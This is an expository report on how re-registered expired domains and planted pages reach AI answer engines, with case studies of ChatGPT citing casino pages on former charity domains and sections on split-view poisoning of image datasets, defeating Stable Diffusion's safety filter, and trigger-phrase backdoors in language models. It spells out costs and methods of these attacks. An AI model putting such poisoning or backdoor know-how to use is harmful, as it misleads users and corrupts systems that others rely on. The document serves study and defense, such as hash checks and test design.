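Many answer engines buy their search results from another company instead of building an index. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* cover one such service, which gives customers search output that a language model has processed and summarised. Whether the search company's protection against spam extends to the customer depends on how the search company penalised a spam page and what the customer's software does with the results.

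Removal carries over to AI answers most reliably, because a search engine cannot supply a page it has deleted from its index, whatever the query. It can still return a demoted page, but lower in the results. Microsoft said that Copilot in Bing centres its answers on "high-ranking content from the web", so a demotion in Bing should make a page less likely to reach Copilot. If Bing wrongly ranks a re-registered domain highly, Copilot is more likely to pass that domain's content on to users.

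An AI product that gets its results from another company's search engine may undo that engine's demotion of a page. People rarely look past the first ten results, but software can read fifty. If it then re-sorts them by how directly each passage answers the question, a page the search engine had demoted to 40th place can rank first. Narrow questions carry a similar risk. If only four pages on the web discuss a defunct local charity, even a heavily demoted one will be among the first four results. These risks follow from how retrieval works, but no published test shows how often they occur.

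An answer engine with its own crawler gets no spam filtering from a search supplier, so its operator has to detect abuse itself. The operator cannot copy Google's decisions, because Google sends notices of manual actions privately and publishes no list of penalised domains. This may help explain why ChatGPT could cite casino pages on re-registered domains after Google had banned the practice, though a supplier's failure to filter spam would produce the same visible result.

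Builders who buy search results can ask the supplier whether its paid service applies the same removals and demotions as its public search engine, and how quickly new penalties take effect in the paid service. Builders who use several suppliers need an answer from each, because a page that one has removed can still reach the model through another.

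## Testing whether AI answer engines cite re-registered domains

ChatGPT has cited at least four re-registered domains as sources, all in answers about gambling. Nobody has measured how often this happens, or whether a page on such a domain is cited more often than the same page on a new one. Developers of answer engines could check domains for a change of owner, but this would achieve little unless a domain's past helps its pages get cited, because attackers could otherwise switch to a new domain for a few dollars.

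### Casinos and bookmakers on former charity domains

James Brockbank, the managing director of Digitaloft, found the four domains in a July 2025 investigation. He asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos, bookmakers and similar businesses, then opened the pages it cited and worked out who had run each site before.

NVA's former domain came up when he asked for a no-deposit casino, one that gives new customers a bonus before they deposit money. The page promoted casinos outside GamStop, the British scheme that lets people bar themselves from gambling sites. The domain had a Domain Rating of 76 and about 9,100 referring domains. The other three domains had belonged to a drug and alcohol charity, another charity and a British bag retailer. ChatGPT used all three as sources when it recommended bookmakers.

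Brockbank separately lists the sites of the attorney, the summer camp and a United Nations youth coalition, which he believes were hacked, so they are not evidence about expired domains. The coalition's casino page linked to one outside site, which once belonged to a country hotel and now also covers casinos. ChatGPT cited the coalition's page but not the hotel's old site, so the hotel's site does not count as a fifth case.

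Brockbank was sure that ChatGPT used NVA's old site because of the site's authority. But he also noticed that every page he found was dated within the past month, and he thought ChatGPT preferred recent pages. A recent date or a title that closely matched the question could explain the citations even if the old links had no effect. To separate these explanations, he would have needed to compare similar casino pages on new domains, and he reports none.

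Brockbank also doesn't say how many questions he asked or how many sources ChatGPT cited in total. Four bad sources would be alarming out of 40 but not out of 40,000. He chose gambling partly because it was full of such examples, so the rate there is a poor guide to the rate in medicine or history. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* describes the findings as personal testing and not a comprehensive study. Brockbank's conclusion that ChatGPT was "absolutely not filtering out" repurposed domains goes too far, because a filter that stopped 95% of them would still let some through for a determined searcher to find.

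Some statistical evidence fits his explanation. Dataconomy reports an analysis of 129,000 domains by the SEO company SE Ranking, in which the number of referring domains strongly predicted ChatGPT citations, particularly around a threshold of 32,000. NVA's domain had less than a third of that number. The analysis also shows only a correlation. Sites with many links tend to be well known and have many useful pages, so ChatGPT might cite them just as often if it ignored links.

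Gambling remains a weak spot for chatbots. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* quotes a Gemini response to a user in Poland that described casinos without identity checks as a popular trend in 2026. Its complaint is about unlicensed operators, who don't need an expired domain for a chatbot to recommend them.

### Reboot Online's ten expired domains

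Reboot Online, a search marketing agency, used an invented claim to test whether AI answer engines cite re-registered domains. In *Can AI responses be influenced?*, Sissons describes how the agency put a list of the sexiest bald men of 2025 on the homepage of each of ten expired domains it already owned. Every list ranked the agency's chief executive, Shai Aharony, first. None of the domains had a Domain Rating above 5, and none had previously covered the subject. Reboot publishes a ranking of this kind every year, so press coverage of an earlier list without Aharony was already online.

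The staff then asked several assistants who the sexiest bald man of 2025 was, using new accounts or private browser windows. ChatGPT and Perplexity often put Aharony first. ChatGPT did so only when it searched the web, and left him out when it answered from its training data. Gemini and Claude never named him. Some of Gemini's answers referred to the test sites, so it had apparently found them but relied on other sources. Output from OpenAI's o3 model described Aharony's inclusion on the list as a little suspicious.

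The test shows that a false claim on weak expired domains can reach an AI answer. Reboot did not publish the same lists on matched new domains, so we can't tell whether the domains' past made any difference. The agency chose expired domains because it expected AI systems to discover them sooner, which is plausible but untested. All ten pages also agreed, and an assistant that read several of them may have treated this as confirmation.

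The low Domain Ratings count slightly against Brockbank's explanation. If pages with hardly any inherited links can get into an answer, strong links are not necessary for every question. But a strong domain may matter more for a casino page, which has thousands of competitors, than for a ranking of bald men, which few websites publish.

Sissons gives no success rates, and Reboot's two ways of measuring produced different results. A commercial tracking tool sent the assistants the same question several times a day. Early on, it never found Aharony in ChatGPT's answers, but the staff's manual checks consistently did. Sissons suggests that the tool may have used a different model, or reached ChatGPT through its programming interface instead of the app.

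Reboot later tested damaging claims about a fictional marketer called Fred Brazeal. Sissons says in *Testing competitor sabotage in AI responses* that the agency published the claims on ten established websites and monitored 11 models for months. He does not describe these sites as expired domains, so the results concern established sites in general. Only models from two makers, Perplexity and OpenAI, cited the pages, and counting citations alone would miss how differently they treated the claims. Perplexity included the allegations in its profile of Brazeal, with cautious phrases such as "is reported as", while ChatGPT questioned the sources and pointed out that no reliable outlet supported them.

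### An established domain against new sites

The best controlled evidence comes from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (October 2026), a study of subjects on which the web holds little or no reliable information, known as data voids. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues invented 56 such subjects, including a claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published a single web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in neutral, excited and sceptical wording. Of the 504 answers, 31% included the page's content or a link to it.

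Guerra and colleagues hosted 20 of the pages on a domain more than six years old, which had existing links and pages and which Google indexed automatically. They hosted the rest on new sites at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. They submitted 21 of these to Google by hand and left 15 for search engines to find unaided.

| System | Established domain | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
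|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

Overall, a page on the established domain was almost twice as likely to appear as one on a submitted new site. Guerra and colleagues caution that their comparison does not separate the effects of the domain's age, its web presence, the hosting and the help with indexing. They did not test a change of owner. The new sites are also an imperfect stand-in for newly registered domains, because GitHub Pages normally places sites under its own well-known domain.

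Another problem is that all 20 pages in the first column shared one domain, while the 21 in the second were spread over three. If that one domain happened to do unusually well in Google, it could have produced most of the gap. Asking more questions would not have fixed this, since each would have tested the same domain again.

The results also differed between systems. Gemini used pages on the established domain more than five times as often as those on submitted new sites. ChatGPT used the new sites slightly more often, which is hard to reconcile with Brockbank's view that a domain's authority drives its citations. Gemini may follow Google's ranking more closely. That would also fit with Reboot's weak domains having no effect on Gemini, but the two tests used different questions and probably different models.

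The final column suggests that an old domain could also help its new owner's pages by getting them found sooner, even if the old links add nothing to their ranking. None of the unsubmitted pages appeared in an answer, presumably because the search indexes had not picked them up, but crawlers may already visit an old domain regularly.

Guerra and colleagues found a caveat or other sign of doubt in only 40 (27%) of the 149 answers that cited or used a false page's content. Answers to sceptical questions contained more warnings, but sometimes still used the false pages.

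### What larger surveys counted

Several larger studies have measured how often AI search engines cite undesirable sources, but none recorded whether the cited domains had changed owners.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, December 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on nearly 56,000 queries. Of the 125,555 domains that the eight engines returned, 439 were malicious, or about 0.35%. This figure includes Google and Bing, so it is not a rate for AI search. By engine, the share ranged from 0.23% for Google and Perplexity to 0.42% for Bing, with ChatGPT at 0.32%.

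Zhang and colleagues checked domains on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from 97 security vendors, and counted a domain as malicious if at least two vendors had flagged it. They also recorded each domain's subject, traffic and, where available, credibility rating, but not its creation date or earlier owners. This method, like Infoblox's, would tend to miss planted claims, so the 439 malicious domains could include some re-registered ones and leave out many others.

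Zhang and colleagues plan to release their data, and their list of domains could still supply the denominator that Brockbank's investigation lacks. Other researchers could trace the ownership history of a random sample. If 1% of the cited domains had passed to an unrelated owner, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. If the sample contained none, the true share would probably be below 0.3%. The researchers would have to check who owned each domain in the summer of 2025, when the engines returned it, because some will have changed owners since.

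For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of the sources as AI-generated. That category would include the articles on Cambridge Analytica's old domain, but also accurate pages that a company wrote with AI on a domain it has always owned.

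*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a shopping test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Some of the shops posed as retailers that had closed. A fraudster can do this on the retailer's expired domain or on a new domain with a similar name, and the published percentages do not separate the two.

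Attackers can also reach AI answers without buying a domain. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a Chinese marketing network that publishes paid recommendations through accounts on large content platforms. In October 2026 they asked nine assistants questions like those the network's articles target. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the upper one also counts any page that names the client, which can include genuine coverage. These shares apply to subjects the network chose, so they would be much too high for ordinary questions.

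Unlike the expired-domain investigators, Tang and colleagues also counted all the cited pages they could retrieve and compared the network's clients with leading brands it does not promote. On eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named the leading brand.

### How far spam filters carry over to AI search

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI search systems against five spam techniques, but re-registering expired domains was not one of them. The researchers collected 1,000 spam sites that had succeeded on Google and ran the matching queries through the systems, which blocked 99.78% of the attacks. The five techniques were burying promotions in copied text, redirecting visitors from hacked sites, showing crawlers a different page, stuffing pages with keywords and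 building networks of sites that link to each other.

The way the systems blocked these attacks also gives little reason to expect the same success against re-registered domains. The queries were illegal or trending search terms, not ordinary questions. ChatGPT did not search the web for 76% of them, and in about seven out of ten of those cases it had misclassified the query as a statement. Other systems reworded the query before searching. When Chen and colleagues entered the reworded queries into Google, 98% no longer brought up the spam site, which had evidently depended on the exact words. A readable page that answers a common question depends less on exact wording.

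Chen and colleagues also found that most of the systems favoured highly ranked domains, and they warned that this trust could backfire if someone compromised a reputable site. An old charity domain might benefit from the same trust. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that most AI engines, though again not ChatGPT, cited less-visited domains than Google did. Both teams ranked domains by popularity, but a defunct charity's domain can have thousands of links and almost no visitors, so neither result shows how these systems would treat it. The models that Chen and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, are also several generations old.

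A case from 2026 shows why search rankings cannot replace a test of the assistant itself. Gabe's *Surging in ChatGPT, Dead in Google* follows a site full of AI-generated articles on a sensitive subject, though it does not describe the site's domain as expired. Google hardly showed the site, but it ranked well in Bing, and a tracking tool recorded ChatGPT citing it for more than 90,000 prompts. Bing removed the whole site on 10 July. By 3 August the tool's count had risen to 464,000 responses.

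Removing the site from a search index did not visibly stop ChatGPT from citing it, although removal should be the surest way to keep a page out of AI answers. ChatGPT was citing very recent articles from the site, so an old copy of Bing's results could not easily explain the citations. Gabe suspects that OpenAI was using its own index or another supplier's, but he could not confirm either.

A search engine can also keep returning a domain that has already lapsed. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), describes 36 addresses on dead domains that a search engine still returned. Someone could register those domains and plant commands for AI agents on them. Antipov notes that nobody has proved any mass abuse, so the 36 addresses are evidence that this could happen, not that AI answer engines have cited such domains.

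### A test with matched new domains

To find out whether a domain's past matters, researchers would have to publish the same kind of claim on re-registered domains and on new ones. For each re-registered domain, they would register a new name with the same ending and a similar length, and host both sites in the same way. They would then write two pages, each about a different invented subject, such as a small museum. The pages would be identical except for the names and a few details, and a coin toss would decide which page went on which domain.

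Because each domain would have its own museum, the researchers could tell which page an assistant used even if it repeated a museum's founding date without a link. The pages also couldn't confirm one another, as Reboot's ten lists could. Before publishing anything, the researchers would ask every assistant about every museum to make sure no assistant already had an answer.

The researchers would score each answer on four separate outcomes, because a page can pass one and fail the next.

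| Outcome | What counts | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The system fetched the page while preparing its answer | Whether a missing page was rejected or never found |
| Cited | The answer links to the page | Whether readers see the domain presented as a source |
| Repeated | The answer contains the false claim, with or without a link | Whether the claim itself reached the reader |
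| Doubted | The answer questions the claim or its source | Whether the reader got a warning |

The difference between retrieval and citation has become more important, because Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT has been retrieving more pages per answer while citing fewer domains. Counting only citations could therefore understate the exposure. Retrieval is also the hardest outcome to observe. Guerra and colleagues could see the retrieved pages only for ChatGPT, whose interface revealed them. A site's visitor log helps, but it doesn't record when an assistant reads a stored copy.

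Reboot's conflicting measurements are a good reason to ask the questions through the ordinary apps, with web search switched on. The people scoring the answers should not know which pages were on re-registered domains. Researchers would also need to repeat the questions over several weeks. Guerra and colleagues waited 25 days, until more than 80% of each system's results matched those of its previous run.

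Researchers should report the results both for all the test pages and for only those that search engines had indexed. If the re-registered domains did better in the first comparison but not in the second, their advantage would come from being found sooner, not from old links making the assistants more likely to cite them.

### Why the test needs about 200 domains in each group

Suppose assistants cite 10% of the pages on new domains and 20% of those on re-registered domains. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of domains needed in each group:

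domains per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two citation rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 domains per group.

The test should count domains rather than prompts, because questions about the same domain can all fail for the same reason. If the search index has missed a page, for example, all 20 questions about it will fail. Asking 20 questions about each of ten domains produces 200 answers per group, but citation rates of 10% and 20% would still mean one cited domain against two, a difference that could easily be chance.

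The data-void study gives a rough idea of how much repeated questions help. After accounting for the factors they had varied, Guerra and colleagues attributed 37% of the remaining variation to differences between the subjects, each of which had its own page. With answers about the same page that similar, 20 of them provide only as much information as two or three independent answers. Averaging many answers per domain would reduce the number of domains needed, but the test would still need about 70 per group, no matter how many questions it included.

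The number of domains needed also depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a gap like the one between the established domain and the submitted new sites, 56% against 29%, would take about 50 domains per group. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15% would take almost 700 per group.

A study on this scale is feasible, since *Domains Do Change Their Spots* reports buying 201 expired domains. At $15 each, the average for the cheap sales that NameBio listed, 200 domains would cost about $3,000. Buying 200 domains like NVA's would cost $540,000 at the $2,700 that Sable Squirrel paid on average. An affordable test would therefore mostly cover weak domains and could miss an advantage that only strong ones have. Researchers could avoid the expense by borrowing some of the expired domains that Infoblox already holds.

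The researchers would also be partly responsible for people who visit the domains looking for the former owners. They should exclude domains that belonged to clinics and crisis services, refuse email meant for the old organisations, and remove the invented pages afterwards, as Guerra and colleagues did with theirs. If the domains expired again, someone else could buy them, so somebody would have to keep renewing them or offer them back to their former owners.

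False claims about an invented museum are easier to plant than false claims about a well-covered subject, because no other pages compete with them. A variation on the test would put two pages about the same invented museum online, one on a re-registered domain and one on a new domain, with different founding years. If assistants gave each year about equally often, the domain's past would not be influencing them. About 85 comparisons with a clear winner would be enough to detect a preference of 65% to 35%. The result would be more relevant than the original test's to crowded subjects such as casinos, where an assistant has to choose between sources that disagree.

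## Checking that a stored list of web addresses still returns what was indexed

An AI system with a stored list of addresses can avoid relying on search rankings, but the list usually records only where each page was, not what it contained. A domain's new owner can therefore replace a page without changing the list.

### The original check and the later download

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues named this attack split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They studied ten datasets that pair each image's address with a caption or label. The datasets don't include the images themselves because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, so each user downloads them from the original websites.

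The dataset's makers fetch each image at one time, t₁, and a user downloads whatever is at the same address at a later time, t₂. Suppose the makers find a photograph captioned "a ripe apple" on a fruit grower's website in March 2021. The grower's domain expires in 2022, and a stranger registers it and puts a picture of a dog at the same address. A researcher who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets the picture of the dog with the caption "a ripe apple".

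The makers' check at t₁ may have been thorough, but it applied to the grower's file. Comparing the list with the published original at t₂ would reveal nothing, because the address and the caption are the same as before. The stranger doesn't need to know when anyone will download the image, since holding the domain covers every later date. (The same paper's other attack, which times edits to Wikipedia just before a snapshot, needs no expired domain.)

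### How much of the datasets was for sale

In May 2022 and again in August, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They called a domain expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it in the domain name system. They counted an expired domain as "buyable" if at least one registrar offered it for sale that August. They left out names that squatters held and were offering for resale.

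These definitions measure what an attacker could still acquire. If a stranger had already registered a domain and set up a website on it, the lookups would have succeeded and the domain would have counted as healthy. The lookups therefore do not measure the share of images that had already passed to new owners.

For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 700 million images. That is about 40,000 images in the first and 70,000 in the second, at no more than 0.15 cents each. Older datasets contained more expired domains, so a buyer could control a larger share of their images.

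Even a new dataset can point to expired domains. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, during the study, and that day 0.1% of its images were already on domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the first domains to expire before the release.

The release-day figure is from the latest version of the paper, dated May 2024. An earlier version gave a share of 0.15%, based on a budget of $10,000. Its range for all ten datasets, 0.02% to 0.79%, was based on the same budget, although the latest version repeats that range alongside the smaller budget.

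### Counting the people who still download old lists

An attacker gains nothing by buying a dataset's expired domains if everyone has already finished downloading the dataset. To find out how many people were still downloading these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each, choosing the three available domains with the most images and three others at random. Their server answered every image request with "not found" and logged about 15 million requests a month, or about six a second.

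Many of those requests came from search crawlers and other visitors, so the researchers counted a download only if a single IP address met two conditions within some period:

- Recall. It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the researchers' domains, including at least one from each of the six.
- Precision. At least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

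The effect of each rule is clearest for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a list of 3.3 million captioned images.

| Rule applied | IP addresses left | Image requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| Precision only | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| Recall only | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

The recall rule does most of the filtering. It removes 97% of the addresses but keeps more than 60% of the requests, which is what we would expect if a few people were downloading the whole list while thousands of others fetched a handful of files. As further evidence, many visitors requested images in the same random order as the published list, which a crawler following links would be very unlikely to do.

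Across the ten datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The count is probably low because it misses people who spread a download over several IP addresses or downloaded a smaller dataset drawn from one of the ten. But the server log doesn't show what people did with the images, and some may never have used them to train a model.

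The practice has continued. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports on a crawl of another address list, DataComp, as it stood in April 2026. The crawl used img2dataset, the program that had made about three quarters of the requests to Carlini's domains. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster images, from its published addresses. Its downloader rejects incomplete files and error pages returned in place of images, and replaces dead links with other addresses from the list. Those precautions would not stop a domain's new owner from supplying a complete, valid image.

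### The search for a real attack

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched for domains whose images and ownership had both changed since the dataset's release.

The original images were available for CC3M. Among domains with more than ten images, a comparison by visual similarity found just one that met both conditions. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement in place of every image. An exact comparison of the files found the squatter's domain and two others, but those two had never changed hands. Their records had lapsed for a while, and their owners had saved the images in a different format.

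The search of LAION-400M was less conclusive. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images differed from the originals, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one such image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. A large attack would probably have been among those 700, but the researchers could easily have missed a small one. The simulated attack described below needed only 1,000 images for each target.

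The ownership check relied on registration records, so it may also have missed domains that registrars auctioned before deletion.

### Training a model on replaced images

Someone who buys a domain can change the pictures but not the captions, which are in the published list. To test whether changing only the pictures is enough, the researchers trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M after replacing some images in their own copy. CLIP models learn from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar numerical codes. They can then sort new pictures by comparing their codes with those of possible labels.

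For the first test, the researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were on domains that could be bought. They then replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered dataset should learn to match that picture with the label, and this worked for 60% of the labels. Each set of 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset.

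The second test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses CLIP codes to block pictures that resemble listed sexual concepts. The researchers paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, again using 1,000 captions for each picture. The filter blocked the harmless pictures in about 90% of cases (above 90% according to the main text, 90% according to the appendix). The domains for each test would have cost no more than $1,000.

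Each test had ten targets, so these rates mean six and nine successes, all in one trained model. These results show that the attack can work without control of the captions, but the percentages are rough. Both tests also concern how a model classifies a particular picture, so they are not evidence about false statements in written answers.

### Comparing the file with its hash

Dataset makers can protect a dataset by publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it. The makers compute the string when they index the page. The user's software computes it again when it later downloads the page, and discards the file if the two strings differ.

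Short text files are enough to show how this works, and what it costs.

| Contents of the file | Start of its SHA-256 hash | Result at download |
|---|---|---|
| hello world | b94d27b9 | Keep: matches the published hash |
| hello | 2cf24dba | Discard: a word is missing |
| hello world, followed by a line break | a948904f | Discard, though a reader would see no difference |

The case in the third row is a serious problem for real datasets, because websites often resize images or save them in new formats. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes from 2018. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. The search for a real attack had found only one squatter among the dataset's larger domains, so nearly all of those images had probably changed for harmless reasons.

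Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes because they describe roughly how an image looks. They would save many of the 1.8 million images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

A hash also protects only against changes made after somebody computed it. If a domain changes hands in May and the dataset's makers add hashes in June, the hashes will match the new owner's files.

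### What the dataset makers adopted

The researchers warned the makers of all ten datasets, and six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images.

| Dataset | Check on the images when studied | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | None | SHA-256 |
| LAION-5B, in three parts | None (a hash covered only the address and caption) | SHA-256 for all three parts |
| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M | None | SHA-256 for both |
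| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash | No change reported |
| VGG Face | None | No change reported |
| FaceScrub and PubFig | Cryptographic hashes | Already had them |

The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks the hashes during a download. It works only if the user switches it on and the dataset includes hashes, so their claim that it prevents the attack for anyone using the tool is too strong. Two datasets already had hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each, they found only one per dataset that could verify them. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

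The makers of LAION-400M kept the hash check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more datasets were released without hashes even after the Carlini paper was public.

The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. Both points are fair. Hashing files and rechecking them later was a well-known remedy, and *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends it for stored hospital scans. But dataset makers had left it out, and they can lose more than half of their usable images by adopting it.

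### Snapshots, recrawled indexes and live fetches

A system that answers questions from text can read a frozen snapshot, an index that a crawler refreshes, or the live page. Which one it reads determines when a page published by a domain's new owner can affect the answer.

| What the system reads | When a new owner's page gets in | When it drops out | Earlier version for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
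| Frozen snapshot | Only if the takeover came before the snapshot | When somebody deletes it | The snapshot itself |
| Recrawled index | At the next crawl | At the first crawl after the page is gone | The previous crawl, if the operator keeps it |
| Live fetch | At the next question | As soon as the page is gone | None, unless somebody saved one |

Crawling less often does not reduce the average exposure. Suppose a crawler visits every 30 days and a false page is online for three days. The crawler has a one in ten chance of seeing the page, but if it does, the page stays in the index for 30 days, so the average exposure is still three days. Slow crawling replaces many short exposures with a few long ones, which are easier to investigate but each harm more people.

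Real assistants mix live fetching with stored copies. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues published test pages on two of their own domains, asked AI search services about them and watched which requests the domains received. After a page changed, OpenAI's service could give outdated answers for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's could do so for a day or more. All three also reused pages fetched for one customer when answering another. Google's documentation describes a tool that reads a page from Google's index if it is there and otherwise fetches it live.

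These stored copies can keep a new owner's page out of answers for a day, but they can also keep it in answers for a day after it has gone. Services also store failed fetches. When a page on the test domains returned an error and then recovered, Anthropic's service did not try it again during the observation period of up to 11 hours. A former owner who recovers a domain and restores the real page might therefore wait hours for it to reappear in answers.

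The delays also make false answers harder to investigate. If a domain changed hands on Tuesday, an auditor needs to know whether Wednesday's answer used the old page or the new one. None of the services shows users how old its copy of a page is. Anthropic's API gives developers the retrieval time, but Chen, Canini and colleagues found no equivalent for OpenAI or xAI. Both of their test domains were new, and the services may handle established sites differently.

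### Making a reference copy for text

A company with a list of approved pages can save each page, or a hash of it, on the day somebody approves it, so that it has something to compare later copies with. It should store the hash away from the website. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (Gao and Clark, 2026) points out that a hash delivered with a copy proves little, because somebody could have replaced both. The buyer of an expired domain can replace both the pages and any hashes published there.

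Many web pages contain a date, an advertisement or a visitor code that changes at every visit, so a hash of the whole file would rarely match the stored one. The software therefore has to extract the main text and standardize it before hashing, in exactly the same way each time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) describes a check on descriptions of tools for AI agents in which the stored hashes were computed after removing surplus spaces. A second program hashed the text with the spaces left in and wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed.

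Standardising data before hashing it can work very well when the data has a simple structure. Gao and Clark asked AI agents to accept datasets that differed from the original only in notation, such as 64.0 for 64, and to reject those with altered values. The agents accepted 28.5% of the harmless copies when they used an ordinary checksum and 98.8% when they used a hash of the standardised data. With the hash, they also rejected slightly more of the altered datasets. These were small, structured files, though, and standardising notation can't show whether a rewritten paragraph still means the same thing.

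A language model can compare meanings instead. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, took passages that had supported experts' claims in 2023 and had a model judge whether the live pages still supported those claims in October 2026. Of the pages that returned the normal success code, 21.9% appeared to no longer support the claims. But most of these were error pages, requests to prove the visitor was human, or pages whose text had failed to load. After Zhang excluded such cases, 57 of 981 claims (5.8%) had lost their support.

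Zhang did not check who owned the domains, so the 5.8% is not a rate of takeovers. It may include ordinary revisions, and it may miss some takeovers because Zhang excluded cases such as parked domains and unrelated pages. A company that runs this kind of comparison should therefore sort its failures before discarding them, so that it can retry pages that were temporarily blocked and check who owns a domain when an approved address returns an unrelated page.

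Comparing meanings, like comparing perceptual hashes, can miss small changes. If a new owner restores the old site and changes one sentence, the page will still support every claim that doesn't depend on that sentence. An exact hash of the text would catch the change. Exact hashes suit finished documents, such as a published report or an old court ruling, where any change is worth checking. News pages and price lists change so often that the reviewer would get an alarm every day.

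### How many documents it takes to affect a language model

Split-view poisoning applies less directly to training language models, because much of their training text comes from snapshots of the web, such as those in the public archive Common Crawl. A domain's new owner cannot alter an old snapshot, but the domain's new pages can enter the next one. An attacker would still need enough pages to influence the model.

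*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share, so adding clean text gives little protection.

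The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs of fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, meant to teach a model to make a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at around 1,000.

Both experiments trained a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and an ordinary user asking about a charity or a medicine would not type that trigger. Neither experiment planted a false fact, so they don't show that 250 pages on re-registered domains could teach a model a false date.

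Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to planted claims in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to favour that company too. Later training as an assistant weakened the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The effect might be weaker still in today's commercial models, which are far larger, but the study did not test any of that size.

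Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text survives the preparation of training data. They considered comments posted on other people's websites and multiplied three rates:

0.034 (pages with comments) × 0.719 (comments that survive text extraction) × 0.055 (pages that survive filtering) ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. The owner of a re-registered domain would not need a comment section, so the first rate would not apply. The other two would leave about 4% of pages, so the owner would need roughly 6,300 pages to get 250 through. This is only an illustration, because both rates come from comments on pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and filters might treat thousands of new pages on one old domain differently.

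Retrieval has no comparable threshold. A single page can be enough if the assistant reads it for the right question, as the data-void study showed with one page for each invented subject. Verifying every hash while downloading a training set protects the model's training, but the finished assistant can still open one of the same addresses during a conversation and read whatever the current owner has put there.

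## Finding and repairing references that now point to a new owner

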